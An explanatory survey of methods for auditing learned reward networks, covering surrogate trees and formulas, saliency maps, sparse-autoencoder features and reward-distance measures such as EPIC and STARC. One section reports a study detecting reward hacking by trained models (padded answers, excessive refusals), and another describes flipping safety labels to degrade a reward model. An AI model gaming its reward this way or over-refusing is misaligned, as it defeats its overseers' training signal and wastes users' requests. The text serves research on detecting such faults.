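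Extra queries should matter more for rewards than for most models, because a reward network is least reliable where it had little training data, and an ordinary sample also misses those regions. The new inputs have to be plausible, though. If the algorithm draws each quantity separately, it may give a car a distance to the goal that contradicts the car's position. The tree then uses leaves to fit the network's behavior in states that can't exist.

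### Formulas and their length

A formula can follow a smooth reward that a tree can only approximate in steps. Symbolic regression searches for such a formula by combining inputs, constants and operations, fitting the constants, and keeping the expressions that perform best. Early systems evolved the expressions, and newer ones also optimise the constants numerically. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) cites work by Cranmer and colleagues from 2020 among the attempts to build models from expressions that people can examine one at a time.

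The search doesn't produce a single answer, because a longer formula can nearly always fit better. It produces a list with the best formula found at each length. Suppose that for pole angles up to 12 degrees a network's reward is exactly 1 − u² + 0.02 sin(20u), where u is the size of the angle divided by 12. With all angles equally common, the list would look like this:

| Formula | Operations | Mean squared error |
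|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 1.17 − u | 1 | 0.0055 |
| 1 − u² | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 1 − u² + 0.02 sin(20u) | 6 | 0 |

Most people would choose the third formula because the fourth is three times as long and removes only a tiny error. The ripple that the third formula omits moves the best angle from upright to about 0.8 degrees, which is harmless here. In another network, the term omitted for brevity could be the fault the auditor was looking for.

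The limit on a formula's length has to come from what people can read, because statistical criteria can't set it. Those criteria penalise length because a long formula starts to fit the noise when the data are noisy measurements. Bagrow and Bongard train with a penalty based on one such criterion. In the criterion's basic form, one more term has to cut the mean squared error by a fraction of about log(n)/n, where n is the number of data points. That is 0.7% with 1,000 points and 0.01% with 100,000. A distiller can have as many points as computing time allows, so the required improvement shrinks towards zero. A reward network also gives the same output each time for the same input, so the extra terms describe something real about it.

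The length of a formula is also hard to define. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) switched off the usual preference for simple functions in their experiments. Simplicity scores depend on which functions the search may use, and they can differ between two ways of writing the same expression. When two functions fit about equally well, the score can lead to the wrong choice for reasons unrelated to fit.

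### Formulas from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, offer another route to a formula. In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve to a single number, and each node adds up the results:

node = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …

Because each curve φ has only one input, a person can plot it and an algorithm can try to replace it with a named function, such as a sine or a square root. Replacing every curve this way turns the KAN into a formula. To apply this method to a reward network, an engineer would first train a KAN to copy the reward network's outputs and then extract the formula from the KAN. Both steps could introduce errors.

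The standard extraction method takes each curve separately and picks the function that fits it best after shifting and stretching. This is fragile because many functions look alike over a short range. Between −0.5 and 0.5, sin(x) and tanh(x) never differ by more than 0.02, but at x = 5, sin(x) is −0.96 and tanh(x) is 1.00. A small change in training can affect which function the method picks, and a mistake on one curve alters the inputs to the next.

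Sovrano and colleagues measured the effect on ten scientific formulas from a standard benchmark, with 25 function types to choose from. They ran the whole process with three random seeds, which changed the network's starting weights and the split between training and test data. On one formula, the standard method's mean squared error on test data averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210. They then tried each candidate function inside the network, retrained the network briefly, and kept the candidate that gave the lowest overall error. This reduced the average on the same formula to 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The second method is slow because each curve requires 2,500 training steps, 100 for each of the 25 candidates.

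The experiments also varied the network's size, the strength of the penalty on complexity and the number of pruning rounds. The best method for each formula lowered the median error by 14% to 99.8% compared with the standard method. Testing candidates inside the network worked best on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, the best method still fitted each curve separately but started from a KAN with a different type of curve. A faster variant, which learns the choice of functions during training, completed no runs on two formulas at the reference settings.

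None of these experiments involved a reward. Every target was an exact formula that the method could in principle recover, whereas a reward network's outputs may not have a short formula. Extracting a formula from a copied reward is therefore unlikely to be more stable than extraction was in these experiments, and anyone who tries it should repeat it with several seeds before trusting the result.

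Sometimes the curves have no recognisable form even when the KAN is accurate. Bagrow and Bongard trained a standard KAN on sin(x)/x. It predicted well, but no short expression matched any of its active curves to within their tolerance. Their own method puts named functions into the network from the start, alongside the flexible curves, and training switches off the terms that don't help. With this method, short expressions matched all the active curves on the same problem. They report that across a range of tasks the method generally gives more recognisable curves and often much smaller networks, with competitive accuracy on real-world data. They also warn that the formula for a whole network can be unwieldy even when every curve in it is simple.

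### Trees fitted to reward functions

According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos fitted trees to reward functions in 2019 and used them to rank the inputs in two ways. The global ranking came from Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on each input improve the tree. The local ranking came from LIME, a method for explaining a model's output at a single point. Russell and Santos claimed that people can trust the features as explanations of the reward if the two rankings agree well.

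Agreement between the two rankings is a weak test of their fidelity. If the sampled states contain no upright pole on an out-of-bounds cart, both rankings can put the angle first and miss the cart's position. Faithful rankings can also disagree. The Chase task heavily penalizes flying low, so altitude should dominate an explanation of a low-flying state even if distance matters more over the task as a whole.

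It is also unclear how close Russell and Santos's rewards were to a network trained on human data. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) write in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* that only Michaud and colleagues had attempted to interpret deep, learned reward functions. If they are right, Russell and Santos showed that people can extract feature rankings from a tree fitted to a reward, but left open whether the tree would expose the faults of a learned reward.

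The clearest test would be to distil a reward network with a known fault and see whether people can find the fault in the tree. In 2024, Kalra and Brown still listed distilling networks with known unintended consequences as future work. They also suggest using human feedback to correct the nodes and leaves of a faulty tree. They trained their own Atari trees on preferences rather than on a network's outputs, so those trees don't provide this test.

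### Simplifying the reward before fitting

A tree fitted to raw outputs may waste most of its leaves on potential shaping. For example, in a corridor of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9, an agent moves one square left or right at each step and earns 1 for stepping onto square 9. A tree that takes the squares before and after the move as input needs two leaves. If shaping is added with a potential equal to the square's number and γ = 0.99, each step right earns between 0.92 and 0.99, except the step onto square 9, which earns 1.91. Each step left earns between −1.08 and −1.00.

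The tree needs at least ten leaves to reproduce these rewards even to the nearest whole number. It can only compare each square's number with a fixed threshold, and no leaf can hold more than two rightward moves without including a leftward one. An engineer could shrink the tree by adding the direction of movement as an input. Readers would then see a reward for every step to the right, and might not realise that the penalties for stepping back almost cancel it.

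Jenner and Gleave remove the shaping first. Among the rewards that differ from the network's only by shaping, they search for the one that minimizes J, a measure of how hard a reward is to read. They keep the network's reward fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the potential, which is a table in small grids and can be a neural network elsewhere. For sparsity, J is the average size of the reward over a chosen set of transitions. In the corridor, with all 18 possible moves counted equally, this average is 1.05 for the shaped reward and 0.06 for the original, so minimizing J strongly favors removing the shaping. For smoothness, J is the average change in reward from one step to the next. Jenner and Gleave don't believe any single measure captures readability, and suggest showing people the best reward under each of several.

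Shaping should be removed before distillation because removing it does not change the best policy, whereas every simplification in the tree may change that policy. The tree then represents mostly the part of the reward that affects behaviour.

Jenner and Gleave's experiments with mountain car, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, show that the search can also expose errors. They trained one reward network on preferences generated from the true reward, and another on preferences generated from a shaped version of it, to imitate people's tendency to reward progress as well as success. The search simplified both learned rewards, especially the second, but some noise remained. When they applied the same search to shaped copies of the true reward, it recovered simple rewards without that noise. As with the grids, they attributed the remaining noise to real errors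 in the networks. A tree fitted to the simplified rewards would have to describe those errors or smooth them away.

They plotted the simplified rewards and didn't fit surrogates to them, though they describe the search as complementary to other methods of interpretation. Two of their cautions would also apply to a procedure that simplifies the reward and then fits a surrogate. First, shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the network may end up with a different policy from one trained on the equivalent reward that people read. Second, potential shaping covers only some of the changes that leave the best policy the same. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2, and the best policy is the same for both. Replacing 4 and 0 with 2 and 2 makes the reward simpler, but the two versions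 may favor different policies if the probabilities change.

### Surrogates that match the network everywhere

Another response to Rudin's objection is to require a surrogate that matches the network on every input. Vidal and Ferry list compressing models without changing their behaviour among the uses of combinatorial optimisation, which searches large sets of discrete possibilities for a provably best answer. A solver can also check an already fitted surrogate by searching for an input on which it and the network differ by more than a set tolerance. The solver either finds one, which the engineer can add to the data before refitting, or proves that none exists. A held-out test cannot prove this, because it covers only the inputs it contains.

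Problems of this type are hard in general, and the time to solve them can grow very quickly with the size of the model. Vidal and Ferry cite speedups of a thousand to a million times since the early 2000s for one major class, from better algorithms and hardware together, but they still name scalability as an important challenge.

A tree can match a classifier exactly because a classifier has only a few possible outputs, but a reward network's output usually varies continuously, and a tree with constant leaves can match it only to within a tolerance. Suppose the reward is the average of its inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the tree must stay within 0.05 of it everywhere. The tree needs 10 leaves with one input, at least 100 with two, and at least 1,000 with three. A formula takes one line, but only because this reward happens to have a short one.

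Fitted surrogates avoid this growth by approximating the network, so they are wrong on some inputs. Jenner and Gleave's search avoids it by preserving the ranking of policies while letting individual rewards change. But their simplified reward still contains the original network as one of its terms, so people can plot and query it but can't read it as a rule. To get a rule, they have to fit a tree or formula to the simplified reward, and the fitted version is not guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

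## The case for examining the network itself

Michaud and colleagues objected to Russell and Santos's trees because a simplified model can miss some of a reward network's failures. They therefore applied interpretability methods to the network itself and were, as far as they knew, the first to do so for a reward function.

They used three methods. A gradient saliency map shows how strongly the reward responds to a slight change in each pixel:

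saliency of a pixel = |∂R / ∂(pixel)|

An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when each patch of the image is blurred in turn. It suits video frames, where one object covers many pixels. Both kinds of map suggest which inputs matter, and a person can then test the suggestion with hand-made transitions, including ones that would never occur in the environment. Michaud and colleagues also tried other ways of assigning importance to inputs, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

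### A network that rewarded a missing goal

In the first experiment, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 greyscale image. A goal square appeared at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The network received the images before and after each move.

The environment's code computes the true reward by finding the goal in the image before the move and checking whether the agent covers it afterwards. The saliency maps showed that the network depended mainly on the image after the move. An agent that reaches the goal hides it, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if not. They tested this guess with three hand-made transitions.

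| Hand-made transition | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Agent covers one of two goals | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent covers one | 1 | large negative number |

The last result refines the guess. The network in effect subtracts something for each visible goal.

On the original task, the network's outputs closely matched the true reward, so an accuracy test there would have found nothing wrong. A surrogate could easily have missed the fault too. A tree that takes the positions of the agent and the goal as inputs would predict a reward of 1 when the two coincide. It would have almost perfect fidelity on the training transitions, but it could not represent an image without a goal. A tree over pixels could express the shortcut, but the true rule would fit the same transitions equally well. Adding goal-free images to the fitting sample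 would separate the two rules, if someone thought of adding them, and the saliency map gave Michaud and colleagues a reason to think of it.

Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners at once. The network's outputs changed completely, to about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Agents trained on these outputs still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, probably because covering a goal left fewer goals visible, which raised the network's output. The shortcut would fail badly in other environments, such as one the researchers imagine where touching a certain object removes every goal. An agent trained on the network's reward would head for that object and earn no true reward.

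### A network that relied on the score display

The other experiments used two Atari games. Each network took four stacked video frames and learned to predict when the player scores a point. In Breakout, the occlusion maps showed that the ball's position mattered most, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball hits a brick. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most consistently.

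Seaquest and Breakout both display the score, but Breakout updates it one step after the reward. Seaquest updates it immediately, so the network only has to detect that the digits have changed. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the frames, the Breakout network still gave the right rewards at the right times, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier.

They then trained agents for 10 million steps on each reward, with and without the score on the screen. The reward networks had learned only from frames that showed the score.

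| Game | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

The maps correctly predicted which network's outputs would change, but not how the agents would perform. Hiding the score lowered the return of agents trained on the network's reward by 24% in Seaquest, where the network had lost its main cue, and by 37% in Breakout, where the network's outputs had not changed. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score, by 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout. The true reward doesn't depend on the display, so some of the decline must have another cause. The agents may have used the display themselves, or the runs may have varied. Michaud and colleagues give one figure per condition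 and no measure of spread, so the differences are hard to interpret.

Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because they flag major differences along with many irrelevant ones. A saliency map treats every change in output as equally important, including changes of scale or shaping that don't alter the best policy. Michaud and colleagues suggest combining the methods with a measure of difference that ignores such changes. They also warn that the methods could create a false sense of security, because the methods aren't guaranteed to reveal a problem.

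### Splitting a score into features

The reward models used to train chatbots are far larger than these networks. Engineers usually take a language model, replace its final word-predicting layer with a linear layer that outputs one number, and train it on people's preferences between responses. A saliency map can show which words in a response raised the score, but not which property of those words raised it.

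Researchers now look for such properties in the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-describes the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Its encoder computes the strength fᵢ of each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector h from them:

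h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e

Here dᵢ is feature i's direction in activation space, b is a constant vector and e is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Training makes e small while limiting the number of active features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and describes the result as an approximate decomposition.

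If h comes from the layer just before the score, then the score is w·h plus a constant, where w holds the weights of the final linear layer. Substituting the sum for h splits the score as well:

score = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant + w·e, where ωᵢ = w·dᵢ

Each ωᵢ is a reward weight, which stays the same for every response. For example, if a feature for polite wording has weight 0.5 and strength 2, it adds 1 to the score. If a feature for unsupported claims has weight −0.8 and strength 1, it subtracts 0.8. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) computes these weights from the trained autoencoder and the final layer, without running the reward model again. The last term, w·e, is the part of the score that the features leave out.

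### A reward model built on features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the error term by building a new reward model, SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama language model, discarded the layers above it, and attached a linear layer to the features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

SARM never uses the decoder, so the sum is exactly the score. This makes SARM interpretable by design, but it does not directly help an auditor who has to examine an existing reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) also notes that SARM requires retraining or changes to the architecture.

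The largest version, SARM-4B, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better response. The best other model in the comparison scored 72.5. With a randomly initialised layer in place of the trained encoder, SARM-4B's score fell to 68.4, so the learned features contributed to the result. Making the model readable did not visibly lower its score, but Zhang and colleagues took the other models' scores from a public leaderboard. They did not test the same shortened Llama model with an ordinary linear layer, which would have isolated the effect of using features on the score.

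The sum is also long, since up to 192 of SARM-4B's 65,536 features can contribute to one score. There are too many features to name by hand, so Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o some of the texts that activate each one and asked it to describe what they had in common. The descriptions are loose. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but one of the three sentences printed to illustrate it is a stock offer of further help. If that feature raises a response's score, an auditor can't tell whether the response was ethical or just ended politely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features aren't guaranteed to match human concepts.

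The evidence is better for one safety feature. Changing its weight raised the scores of good responses to safety-related prompts but barely moved the scores of all other responses.

### Features in an existing reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a finished reward model, which had learned from about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. They placed it three-quarters of the way up the model. The layers above can combine the features in complicated ways, so no feature has a fixed reward weight. Shi and colleagues instead ranked features by how differently they responded to preferred and rejected responses:

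contrast = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the feature's total activity on the preferred responses, B is its total activity on the rejected ones, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from dominating. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points out of five.

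To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the preference pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour. They reversed the labels on those pairs and trained a new reward model on the altered data. The table gives benchmark scores for the smaller of their two models after they reversed 5% of the labels.

| How they chose the pairs | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
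| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap in the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Choosing by features harmed safety the most and did not harm ordinary chat. The features were also useful for cleaning the data, as removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2.

These results show that the features identify the training pairs that teach a model about safety. They are weaker evidence about why the original model gives a particular score, because a feature can be active in one layer and have little effect on the layers above. The feature names are uncertain here too. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature's contrast was +0.59, which means it was more than three times as active on the preferred responses as on the rejected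 ones. The feature may respond to harm as a topic, which refusals also mention.

### Detecting responses that exploit the reward

An auditor may have no access to the reward model at all. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, assume access only to a language model from before and after its training on a reward. They show a new network one response from the trained model and four from the original model, and train it to give the trained model's response the highest score. This network serves as a reconstruction of the reward. They then fit a sparse autoencoder to the layer just before its score, which gives every feature a reward weight. With ĥ standing for the rebuilt activations, the main terms of the autoencoder's loss are

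loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(w·h − w·ĥ)²

The term multiplied by λ penalises errors that change the score.

In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 known examples to find the features behind it. They flag a feature if its average contribution to the score on those examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. They flagged 22 features for padded answers, in groups such as repetition and unnecessary caveats, and 19 for excessive refusals.

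Beigi and colleagues then used the combined contribution of the flagged features to detect hacked responses. They measured the detector by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Reward score alone | Simple rule for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test case | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
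| Padded answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The detector beat both alternatives every time. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the method identifies hacking features with over 90% precision, but the detection results don't include that figure. They report precision for hacked responses rather than features, and it lies between 0.78 and 0.84 when averaged over looser and stricter cut-offs.

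Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on knowing roughly what the hacking looks like, so it may miss a kind that nobody has anticipated. It also examines a reconstruction instead of the original reward model. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstruction agreed with the original on 85.8% of preference pairs on average. An auditor may therefore find faults in the reconstruction that the original doesn't have, or miss faults that it does.

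### Autoencoders need a fidelity check

Michaud and colleagues use maps and hand-made inputs to examine the reward network directly, without fitting another model to it. A sparse autoencoder is a fitted model, trained to match the activations as closely as possible within a limit on complexity, much as the pruning penalty limits the leaves of a tree. Their objection to surrogates therefore applies to it too. *reward-lens* acknowledges that autoencoders lose information and that even the full set of features leaves a small fraction of the variation in reward unexplained.

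A small error in reconstructing the activations can cause a large error in the score. Suppose the activation vector has length 100 and the autoencoder fails to rebuild 1% of its squared length. The error vector then has length 10. If w has length 1, the score can be off by anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on the error's direction. If two responses differ by 2 points, an error of that size could reverse their ranking. Beigi and colleagues' loss discourages such errors, but they don't report how large the remaining errors were.

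Like a tree, the autoencoder can have a low average error and still fail on rare cases. It may never learn a feature for a property that appears in one response in 100,000, even if that property earns a high reward.

To check an autoencoder at the last layer, the auditor replaces h with ĥ, recomputes the scores, and counts how many pairs of responses change order. If the autoencoder is at an earlier layer, the auditor first feeds ĥ through the remaining layers. As with a tree, the result holds only for the texts in the test. It also depends on the texts used to train the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues trained theirs on general web text and then on safety data. When they skipped the safety data, reversing 0.5% of the labels lowered the safety score only to 91.1, compared with 83.1 for the full method. The web text alone had evidently not produced the features they needed.

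SARM passes this check automatically because its score is the sum of its features. But a fidelity check can't show whether the features are named correctly. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) observes that features are hard to evaluate because there are no correct labels to compare them with.

### Features that tracked complete answers

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, August 2026) shows how a feature can be given the wrong name. The researchers collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a reinforcement learning run. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations these solutions produced in a Llama language model, and looked for features that separated good reasoning from bad.

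They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when examples lie much closer to their own class than to the other and near 0 when the classes overlap. Over all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that distinguished the classes and plotted the solutions in two dimensions. Much of the rise came from the procedure, because they selected features that separated these solutions and then measured separation on the same solutions.

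Nagilla and colleagues then checked whether something simpler than reasoning could explain the difference. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A classifier that used only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section had been closed reached an AUC of 0.70. One that used the text's words and phrases reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. No features from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text separated the classes. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether a solution is complete.

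The evidence for completeness is less firm than the evidence against reasoning. The AUC of 0.70 varied by 0.20 across the cross-validation splits. The text classifier still scored 0.83 without the digits and answer-formatting words, so the two classes also differ in vocabulary, perhaps because the problems differed in topic or difficulty. All the results come from single runs on small datasets, and the autoencoder describes a language model's activations, not a reward model's.

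The same problem could affect reward models. Shi and colleagues also select features by comparing preferred with rejected responses, and those responses can differ in length, format and tone as well as safety. Hand-made inputs can separate these properties, as they did in the grid. *SteerRM* uses pairs of responses written in different formats to find the features that respond to format. To test for completeness, an auditor could delete the boxed answer from a correct solution and leave the reasoning untouched. If a feature labelled "good reasoning" then switches off, the label is wrong.

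## How to measure whether a surrogate matches a reward network

Trees, formulas and sparse autoencoders all approximate a reward network, so anyone relying on one needs to know how close the approximation is. The usual scores can be badly misleading for rewards, as a small example shows.

An agent starts at s0 and can go either to s1 and then s2, or straight to s3. The run ends at s2 or s3. The surrogate gives a reward of 1 for the step from s1 to s2 and 0 for the other steps. The network gives the same rewards plus potential shaping, a term that can change the rewards of individual steps but not the ranking of policies. The potential is 5 at s1 and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discount. The network therefore gives 5 for s0 to s1, −4 for s1 to s2, and 0 for s0 to s3. Both functions give the path through s1 a total of 1 and the direct path a total of 0, so a good measure should score them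 as a perfect match.

### Errors and correlations in single rewards

The simplest measures compare the two functions one transition at a time:

mean squared error = average of (network's reward − surrogate's reward)²

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the network's rewards

R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the network's average. In the example, the mean squared error is 16.7 and R² is −0.23, so by this measure the surrogate is worse than always predicting the average. The Pearson correlation between the surrogate's values and the network's is −0.83.

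Reward scale also causes problems. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders. R² detects the reversed sign because it divides by the variance of the network's rewards. But a surrogate that doubles the network's rewards has an R² of 0 or less, even though training on it would produce the same agent.

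R² also depends heavily on the reference distribution. Suppose a surrogate for a cart-pole reward network is off by 0.2 in every state. If half the test states have a reward of 1 and half have 0, R² is 0.84. If the states come from a skilled policy and 95% of them have a reward of 1, R² is 0.16. The errors are the same size in both tests, but R² is lower in the second because the network's rewards vary less there.

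Rank correlation removes the dependence on scale by replacing each reward with its position in the order from lowest to highest:

rank correlation = correlation(rank of network's reward, rank of surrogate's reward)

The rank correlation is still −0.87 in the example, because shaping changes the order of the rewards as well as their size. Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, since an agent's behaviour depends on its total reward. Suppose a network gives 1 for a small task and 2 for a large one, while a surrogate gives 1 and 5, so the order is the same. If the agent has time for three small tasks or one large one, the small tasks earn more from the network (3 against 2), but the large task earns more from the surrogate (5 against 3).

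### Agreement on preferences between trajectories

Comparing whole trajectories takes the sums into account:

agreement = share of pairs in which both functions give the same trajectory the higher return

The example has only one pair of complete paths, and the functions agree on it. Shaping doesn't affect that comparison because its terms cancel along a complete run, but they don't cancel in short clips that begin or end in different states. The surrogate gives a higher reward to the single step from s1 to s2 than to the single step from s0 to s3, while the network does the reverse. People usually label short clips, so an auditor who reuses the training comparisons may count harmless shaping as disagreement.

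The choice of trajectory pairs matters as much as the choice of states does for R². Almost any surrogate will agree with the network on how a perfect landing compares with a crash. Pairs of nearly equal trajectories are a harder test, and they are the kind an agent chooses between late in training.

When actions have uncertain results, a surrogate can agree with the network on every pair of trajectories and still rank policies differently. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 4 and 10 under the network and 0, 6 and 10 under the surrogate, so both put them in the same order. One policy always produces the middle trajectory, and another produces the worst or the best with equal probability. The second policy has the higher average return under the network (5 against 4), but the first has the higher average under the surrogate (6 against 5). An auditor could instead compare the choice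 probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model, which depend on the size of the gap between returns. But then doubling the surrogate's rewards would change the score without changing the rank of any policy.

### Removing shaping and scale with EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to remove both shaping and scale before comparing rewards. Let m(s) be the average reward for a move from s to a randomly drawn state under a randomly drawn action, and let M be the average of m over all states. EPIC first adjusts each reward:

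C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

A potential of 5 at s1 takes 5 off the reward of every move out of s1. It also takes 5 off the average m(s1), so subtracting m(s1) puts the 5 back. The term γm(s′) does the same job for moves into a state, and γM removes the constant that is left. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a reference distribution of transitions and turns it into a distance:

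EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying either quantity by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because it doesn't change the correlation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls such a measure a pseudometric, meaning two different functions can have a distance of 0.

To apply EPIC to the example, we draw states uniformly from the four and apply both functions' rules to every pair of states, including pairs the agent can't move between. The adjusted rewards are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. The same formula applied to the raw rewards gives 0.96.

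EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, which connects fidelity with accuracy:

distance(surrogate, true reward) ≤ distance(surrogate, network) + distance(network, true reward)

If both distances on the right are small, the surrogate must be close to the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest a related use, in which interpreting one reward model gives some guarantee about others close to it. The same reasoning applies to reading a surrogate to learn about a network.

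### Moves that cannot happen

The four states form 16 ordered pairs, counting moves from a state to itself, and the agent can make only three of those moves. EPIC's averages use all 16. The network was not trained on the other 13, so its outputs for them could be anything. If it output 0 for all 13, the EPIC distance in the example would rise from 0 to 0.86, even though the rewards the agent can collect would not change.

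Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible transitions, because a different environment might allow them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) reply in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable on such transitions. A home robot never teleports across a room, so its reward network has no basis for scoring that transition. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, they found that including impossible transitions can make EPIC ineffective at comparing learned rewards.

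Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, needs a model of how the environment moves from state to state. It adjusts each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state the agent can reach from s, and S″ is a state it can reach from s′. DARD then uses the same correlation distance as EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues found that, for learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than the baselines.

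DARD still uses some impossible moves. When it adjusts the step from s0 to s1 in the example, S′ can be s3 and S″ is s2, so the last term uses the reward for going from s3 to s2. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such moves are closer to real ones than EPIC's are, and the learned rewards in their experiments were not very sensitive to the difference. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) treat it as a more serious problem in *STARC*, where they describe an environment in which the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does. Two rewards that are both 0 on that cycle, and differ only on moves outside it, rank all policies equally but have a positive DARD distance. They also note that DARD has no proven limit on regret.

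### How STARC adjusts a reward

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. The members differ in how they remove shaping and measure size. One adjustment, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling or VAL, uses the expected return V(s) that a fixed policy would collect from each state:

c(R)(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

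Any fixed policy can be used to compute V. Suppose the agent in the example chooses at random at s0. V(s0) is then 0.5 under both the surrogate and the network, but V(s1) is 1 under the surrogate and −4 under the network. The potential of 5 lowers V(s1) by 5, so adding V(s1) to the reward for the step into s1 cancels the bonus for reaching s1.

| Step | Surrogate | Network | Both after EPIC's adjustment | Both after VAL |
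|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| s1 to s2 | 1 | −4 | 0.69 | 0 |
| s0 to s3 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.5 |

The VAL column shows how much better or worse each step is than the random policy's average from the same state. The step from s1 to s2 gets 0 because the agent has no choice at s1. All of these numbers come from moves that the agent can make.

Averaging rewards over next states also removes a harmless difference that EPIC and DARD leave in. For example, if two next states are equally likely, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2.

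STARC then removes scale by treating each adjusted reward as a list of numbers and dividing it by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares:

STARC distance = ½ × length of [c(R₁) / length of c(R₁) − c(R₂) / length of c(R₂)]

This version runs from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate use the same formula with a different adjustment, which picks the reward vector with the smallest norm among all equivalent rewards. With either adjustment, the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

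STARC depends on the environment's dynamics, but VAL needs only samples from them. In a large environment, an engineer can fix a policy, train a second network to estimate its value function V, and average over sampled transitions. Skalse and colleagues don't regard the need for samples as a meaningful limitation, since reinforcement learning requires sampling anyway. It is a greater limitation for an auditor who has only hospital records and can't try out new treatments. They would have to estimate V from the records or first learn a model of the patients, and errors in either would affect the distance.

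### Why a small EPIC distance can hide a large loss

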